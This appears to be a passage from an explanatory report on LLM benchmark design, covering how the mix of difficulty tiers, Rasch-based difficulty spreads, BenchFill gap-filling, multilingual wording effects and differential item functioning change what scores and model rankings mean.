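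If the scoring is sound, the wording may be harder for models than for people. An irrelevant sentence might mislead a model while students ignore it, or a diagram that is clear on paper might become confusing once a program has turned it into text. The builder can test this with a plainer version that requires the same steps. If the models' accuracy rises to 75 percent and the students' stays at 85, wording explains most of the gap. The question may also resemble a famous puzzle, like the one about the chameleons, and lead models to repeat that puzzle's answer. In that case, putting the question in a new setting should help.

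Suppose only 5 percent of students solve a question and 90 percent of models do. The students may lack a piece of knowledge, such as a theorem that few schools teach. Giving the theorem to a new group of students would show how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing it. If half of them then solve the question, its difficulty label reflects what students had learned more than how much reasoning the question takes.

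Models may also have a shortcut if they can run code. To count the numbers below 10,000 that have some unusual property, a student working by hand may need a clever argument, while a model can use code to check every number. Testing the models without code would show whether this explains the difference. Giving students more time would show whether they failed because the reasoning was too hard or because they ran out of time.

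Models may also have memorised the answer, since exam questions and their solutions are often online. Park and colleagues checked for this and found that GPT-5 did no worse on the exam held after its training data ended. That makes simple recall an unlikely explanation for its overall results, but doesn't rule out recall on individual questions. Changing the numbers in a question is a better way to test for recall on that question, if the new version needs the same steps.

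When the difficulty labels are only people's ratings, as in AraLingBench, the simplest check is to have people answer the questions. If they do as well on the hard questions as on the medium ones, people and models don't disagree about difficulty, and the builder only has to correct the labels.

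## How labels and the spread of difficulty change what a score means

A benchmark's headline score is usually the share of all its items that a model gets right. The number of items in each tier therefore decides how much that tier counts. With two tiers,

score = (share of easy items × accuracy on easy items) + (share of hard items × accuracy on hard items).

Suppose model A gets 90 percent of easy items and 40 percent of hard ones right, while model B gets 84 and 50 percent.

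| Mix of items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 80.0% | 77.2% |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 65.0% | 67.0% |

Model A leads on one mix and model B on the other, although neither model has changed. They tie when 62.5 percent of the items are easy. A builder who adds a few hundred easy questions because they are quick to write could therefore change which model comes first. If B scored higher in both tiers, A could not lead on any mix.

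Rankings of real models also depend on the weights. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also circulated as *RankLLM*, compared plain accuracy with a score that gives more credit for harder questions, using 30 models and 35,550 questions. The models that solve a question share its difficulty points, so each gets more credit when fewer models solve it. The two rankings ordered roughly 33 of the 435 pairs of models differently, mostly pairs with similar scores. For example, GPT-4o had higher accuracy than Gemini 1.5 Pro but ranked below it on the weighted score, because Gemini 1.5 Pro solved more of the medium and hard questions.

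Giving hard questions more weight can reward lucky guesses and faulty questions. One such weighting ranked Qwen2-0.5B, a tiny model with 20 percent accuracy, above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which had 30 percent. Qwen2-0.5B had solved 5.5 percent of the hard questions and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite only 2.4 percent. But many of the questions are multiple-choice, and random guessing would get more than 5.5 percent of those right, so the advantage may be luck. Faulty questions also tend to look hard, so a weak model that happens to match a wrong answer key would get extra credit.

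### Measuring how far a benchmark is from its target

Most benchmarks have more than two levels of difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a benchmark as a distribution on a scale from 0, its easiest question, to 1, its hardest. The paper compares this with a target distribution, the spread of difficulty the builder wants. The distance between the two is how far the questions would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the target.

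Suppose five questions have difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, and the target is an even spread. Five evenly spread questions would be at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. To match them, the questions would have to move by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The distance from the target is the average of these moves, 0.2.

Sun and colleagues prove that this distance limits how much a benchmark can distort one model's lead over another:

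distortion of the lead ≤ steepness × distance,

where steepness is the fastest rate at which the lead changes as questions get harder. The example of models A and B shows how this works. Put all the easy items at 0.25 and all the hard ones at 0.75. A leads by 6 points on easy items and trails by 10 on hard ones, a change of 16 points over a distance of 0.5, so the steepness is 32 points per unit. If the builder wanted equal numbers of easy and hard items but wrote 80 percent easy ones, 30 percent of the items would have to move by 0.5, which makes the distance 0.15. The limit is 32 × 0.15, or 4.8 points.

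In this case the distortion reaches the limit. B leads by 2 points on the intended mix, but A leads by 2.8 on the actual mix, a shift of 4.8 points. If the steepness were the same and B had led by more than 4.8 points on the intended mix, it would have led on the actual mix too. In practice the distortion is often smaller than the limit. A builder has to estimate the steepness from models' answers.

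### Uneven benchmarks and benchmarks with gaps

Sun and colleagues applied this to 25 well-known benchmarks. For 21 of them, they fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, allowing for guessing on multiple-choice questions. They used published results for the other four, which test AI agents. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 from an even spread. Eight had a gap of at least 0.10, meaning that at least a tenth of the scale in one stretch had no questions. The table gives some examples.

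| Benchmark | Questions | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AMC23 (school mathematics contest) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME25 (invitational mathematics exam) | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |

An uneven spread of difficulty and gaps in the difficulty scale can occur separately. ScienceQA has questions at almost every level of difficulty, but far too many at some levels for an even spread. AIME25's questions are spread more evenly, but there are only 30, so parts of the scale are empty.

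Gaps in difficulty matter when developers use a benchmark to track a model's progress during training. If a benchmark has no questions with difficulty between 0.4 and 1, and a model improves only on problems between 0.5 and 0.9, the model's score will stay the same however often the developers repeat the test. An improvement over a range wider than the largest gap must include at least one question, so developers can detect it by repeating the test enough times.

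That is a worst case, and the Rasch model suggests that it may be uncommon. In that model, a rise in ability from 0 to 1 increases the chance of solving a question of difficulty 1 from 27 to 50 percent, and a question of difficulty 3 from 5 to 12 percent. Questions on either side of a gap would therefore usually show some progress. A gap is more likely to hide progress when training helps with only a narrow kind of problem.

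Faulty questions can also affect these measurements, because the hardest question sets the top of the scale. Suppose a benchmark's sound questions have Rasch difficulties from −2 to 2, and one question with a wrong answer key has a difficulty of 4. Until the key is corrected, the hardest sound question is at 0.67 instead of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no questions between it and the faulty one.

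### Why an even spread is only a default

Sun and colleagues recommend spreading questions evenly across the difficulty scale when a benchmark's builder doesn't know where on the scale two models will differ. Suppose model B leads model A by an average of 10 points across the whole scale, but 80 percent of the benchmark's questions are in the easier half. If B's whole lead is in the harder half, where it would be 20 points, the benchmark will show a lead of only 4. An even spread shows 10 points wherever the lead is, and Sun and colleagues prove that no other spread can guarantee this.

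Whether a benchmark's questions are evenly spread in difficulty depends on how its builder measures difficulty. Questions with Rasch difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 are evenly spaced on the Rasch scale, but their error rates are unevenly spaced for a respondent with ability −2, who has a 50 percent chance of solving the first question, 12 percent the second and 2 percent the third.

A benchmark builder who knows what the test is for can usually choose a better mix of easy, medium and hard questions. If 80 percent of the requests to a help line are easy, a test of models for that help line should have about the same share of easy questions. A test meant to separate the strongest models needs mostly hard ones. In IndiaFinBench, for example, Pall found that all 12 models answered 143 of the 406 questions correctly and that all 12 missed another 5. Removing these 148 questions wouldn't change the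 order of the models, but it would lower their average accuracy from 80 to about 71 percent, which would mislead someone who wants to know how often models correctly answer questions like those in the full benchmark.

Some evidence suggests that a more even spread of difficulty gives more consistent rankings. Sun and colleagues removed questions from eight mathematics benchmarks to even out the difficulty of each, then compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the models' average scores on the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Removing questions at random raised it only to 0.895. About three fifths of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79, and three of the eight didn't improve. The comparison benchmarks weren't evenly spread either, so the experiment shows better agreement with other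 mathematics tests, but not necessarily a more accurate ranking.

### Filling the gaps with BenchFill

A builder can also add questions where a benchmark has too few. Sun and colleagues developed a method called BenchFill for this:

1. Find the largest gap and aim for its midpoint.
2. Take four existing questions with difficulties close to that target, and have a language model write four new versions of each.
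3. Have a second model check the answers, and discard versions with wrong ones.
4. Give the remaining versions to the original panel of models and estimate their difficulty from the results.
5. Repeat with the closest versions found so far, for up to eight rounds, then have at least three people check the best one.

Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33 percent on average, close to the 35 percent that perfectly placed questions would achieve. Writing the same number of new versions of randomly chosen questions, without the repeated search, reduced it by only 18 percent.

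The researchers also tested whether filling a gap in difficulty makes progress easier to detect. They gave three models extra training to improve them around a gap in one of three AIME exams, and tested each model 32 times per question before and after. On the original 30 questions, the models gained between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points, which could be due to chance. With one BenchFill question added to each exam, they gained 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points, all statistically significant.

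Almost all of the extra gain came from the added questions. The published averages imply that accuracy on those three questions rose by 72, 84 and 100 points. BenchFill found questions that the training had affected, but a single question can't show whether a model got better at all problems of that difficulty or only at problems like that one. Several different questions in each gap would be stronger evidence. The researchers have since released larger versions of four contests, including one that grew from 40 questions to 80.

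BenchFill rewrites questions to reach a target difficulty value, but it doesn't control what makes them difficult. In one published example, a problem about 6 black rooks on an 8-by-8 chessboard became one about 7 rooks on a 9-by-9 board, which hardly changes the wording. But the model that rewrites the questions is told only to make them harder or easier in the same style, so a new version could also reach its target by being harder to read.

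### What a drop from easy to hard can mean

A lower score on the hard tier is evidence of weak reasoning only if the hard questions need more reasoning and aren't harder for the model in some other way. Comparing two models' drops from the easy tier to the hard tier can also mislead if one model knows the language better, even though both answered the same questions. Consider a benchmark in a less-resourced language, one with little text for training models. All its questions need the same number of reasoning steps, but the "easy" ones have plain wording and the "hard" ones complex wording. Model C reasons better than model D but knows the language less well. Assume that a model always fails a question it misunderstands.

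| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly after understanding the question | 90% | 80% |
| Understands plain questions | 90% | 98% |
| Understands complex questions | 60% | 90% |
| Score on "easy" questions | 81% | 78% |
| Score on "hard" questions | 54% | 72% |
| Score with equal numbers of each | 68% | 75% |

In a language that both models understood perfectly, C would score 90 percent on each tier and D 80 percent, so C is the better reasoner and reasons equally well on every tier. But if the builder calls this a reasoning test, D appears to reason better and C appears to fail when problems get deeper.

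Something similar happens with real models. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems in ten languages. The model does most of its reasoning in English whatever the language of the question. In one version of the test, they inserted a correct English translation at the start of its reasoning. The table gives the model's accuracy on three levels of the PolyMath benchmark, each with 125 problems.

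| Level | English | Swahili | Swahili, with the English meaning supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (school mathematics) | 96.5% | 29.3% | 88.0% |
| Medium | 74.7% | 45.6% | 67.5% |
| High (contest mathematics) | 53.9% | 28.8% | 50.4% |

In English, accuracy fell steadily from the lowest difficulty level to the highest. In Swahili, the model did much worse on the lowest level than on the medium one, and about as badly as on contest problems. This is probably because school problems use more everyday words, while contest problems use more mathematical notation. In one school problem about oranges, the Swahili text confused the model, and it ignored the condition that one orange was bad. When the model was given the English meaning, accuracy again fell from the lowest level to the highest, so the model could already do most of the mathematics.

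Kang and colleagues found that misunderstanding explained most of the difference between languages at every level. The effect will probably be smaller for larger models, which tend to know more Swahili. It involves the whole language rather than tangled sentences in particular, but it leads to the same mistake. Someone who saw only the Swahili scores would think the model was almost as bad at school mathematics as at contest mathematics.

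### Differential item functioning

Educational testers have a method for finding questions that show *differential item functioning*, which means that people of the same ability in two groups have different chances of getting the question right. A lower pass rate in one group isn't enough to show this, because that group may just be weaker at the subject.

To study wording, a builder could measure models' language skill with a separate grammar test and divide them into stronger and weaker readers. The builder would then match the two groups on plainly worded reasoning questions, and check whether they still differ on a wordy one. Suppose 80 models answer a wordy question, with these results:

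| Score on plain questions | Stronger readers | Weaker readers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 of 20 right | 8 of 20 right |
| High | 18 of 20 right | 15 of 20 right |

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into a single odds ratio. For each band, the builder multiplies the number of stronger readers who were right by the number of weaker readers who were wrong, and divides by the number of models in the band. The sum of these figures is then divided by the same sum with right and wrong swapped:

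(12 × 12 ÷ 40 + 18 × 5 ÷ 40) ÷ (8 × 8 ÷ 40 + 2 × 15 ÷ 40) = 2.5.

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The natural logarithm of 2.5 is about 0.9, so the question is roughly 0.9 points harder on the Rasch scale for weaker readers than for stronger readers of the same ability. With only 80 models, the margin of error is about 1 point, so this result could be due to chance. The builder should look for a pattern across many wordy questions.

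In *Linguistic Complexity, Schematic Representations, and Differential Item Functioning for English Language Learners* (2009), Maria Martiniello, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, found such a pattern among schoolchildren. She used results from 68,839 fourth-grade students, including 3,179 English learners, who took an American state's mathematics test. Ten experts rated the grammar and vocabulary of each question, and linguists analysed its clauses and phrases. Across 34 questions, linguistic complexity had a correlation of 0.58 with how much harder a question was for English learners than for other students of the same mathematical ability.

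Equations, tables and diagrams that showed how the quantities were related reduced the effect. For a question with a complexity score of 12 (the scores ranged from 5 to 13), Martiniello's model predicts an extra difficulty of about 0.74 without such an aid and 0.08 with one. This supports the view that the students had more trouble with the text than with the mathematics, since a diagram helps them understand the question without simplifying the calculation.

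The method can miss a problem that affects the whole test. Suppose tangled wording makes every question in a benchmark 1 point harder for weaker readers. A Rasch model fitted to the answers will estimate those readers' abilities 1 point too low and show no differential item functioning, so the groups will appear to differ in reasoning. Matching them on plainly worded questions, as in the example above, avoids this.

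Matching on the wrong ability can also create false alarms. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared models from different developers on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. When they matched the models on a single refusal score, pass rates on some items differed between developers. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched the models on separate scores for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. Matching on the single score had probably grouped models with different strengths as equally able. The comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic, too few for reliable conclusions about single items.

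*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared the same questions in different languages, rather than comparing groups of models. About 100 open models with under 20 billion parameters answered MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems, in 11 languages, and part of Global MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, in seven. Because a model can be weaker overall in one language, the researchers first aligned the difficulty scales using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks changed least between languages. They then checked whether each remaining question was harder or easier than in English.

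Dhar and colleagues found that, on average, 48 percent of the MGSM questions they tested and 32 percent of the Global MMLU questions had changed significantly. For Swahili, the figures were 63 and 69 percent. The mathematics in MGSM is meant to be the same in every language, so most of these changes probably come from the translation or from how well the models know the language. Someone who translates a benchmark therefore can't assume that its easy, medium and hard labels still apply. Dhar and colleagues suggest checking individual questions and retranslating or removing those that change most.

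### Real tasks are badly worded too

People often ask badly worded questions, so some tests can reasonably give a lower score to a model that can't cope with them. In a test for a model that will answer customers' emails, for example, differential item functioning on wordy questions isn't a flaw, because the test is supposed to favour better readers.

Pall similarly argues that IndiaFinBench's literal scoring rule is a poor measure of a model's knowledge of financial regulation, but a fair test for a company whose software would reject the same answers because of their format.

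The builder has to decide in advance which wording is part of what the test measures. Martiniello left mathematical terms out of the complexity ratings because a mathematics test is meant to check whether students know them. For a dissertation on mathematics and biology tests, *Examining the Effects of Linguistic Complexity on Emergent Bilinguals' Academic Content Performance*, Rowe had four raters count five grammatical features in each question and judge whether each feature was relevant to what the question was supposed to test. A builder who has ruled out difficult wording, as Mozafari and colleagues did for PARSE, can't later defend such wording as realistic.

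The wording also has to be realistic. Customers misspell words, leave out details and mention three problems in one sentence, but they rarely nest relative clauses or use rare words like "puisne". A model could handle the tangled question about Cara and still misunderstand an email that never names the product. The best source of questions for testing how models handle real requests is a sample of those requests.

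Even then, plainly worded and complexly worded questions should be scored separately, because different users will have different mixes of them. In the invented example of models C and D, C is slightly better on plainly worded questions and D is much better on complexly worded ones. A company should choose C if fewer than about 13 percent of its customers' questions have complex wording, and D if more do. It can't work that out from the models' average scores of 68 and 75 percent.
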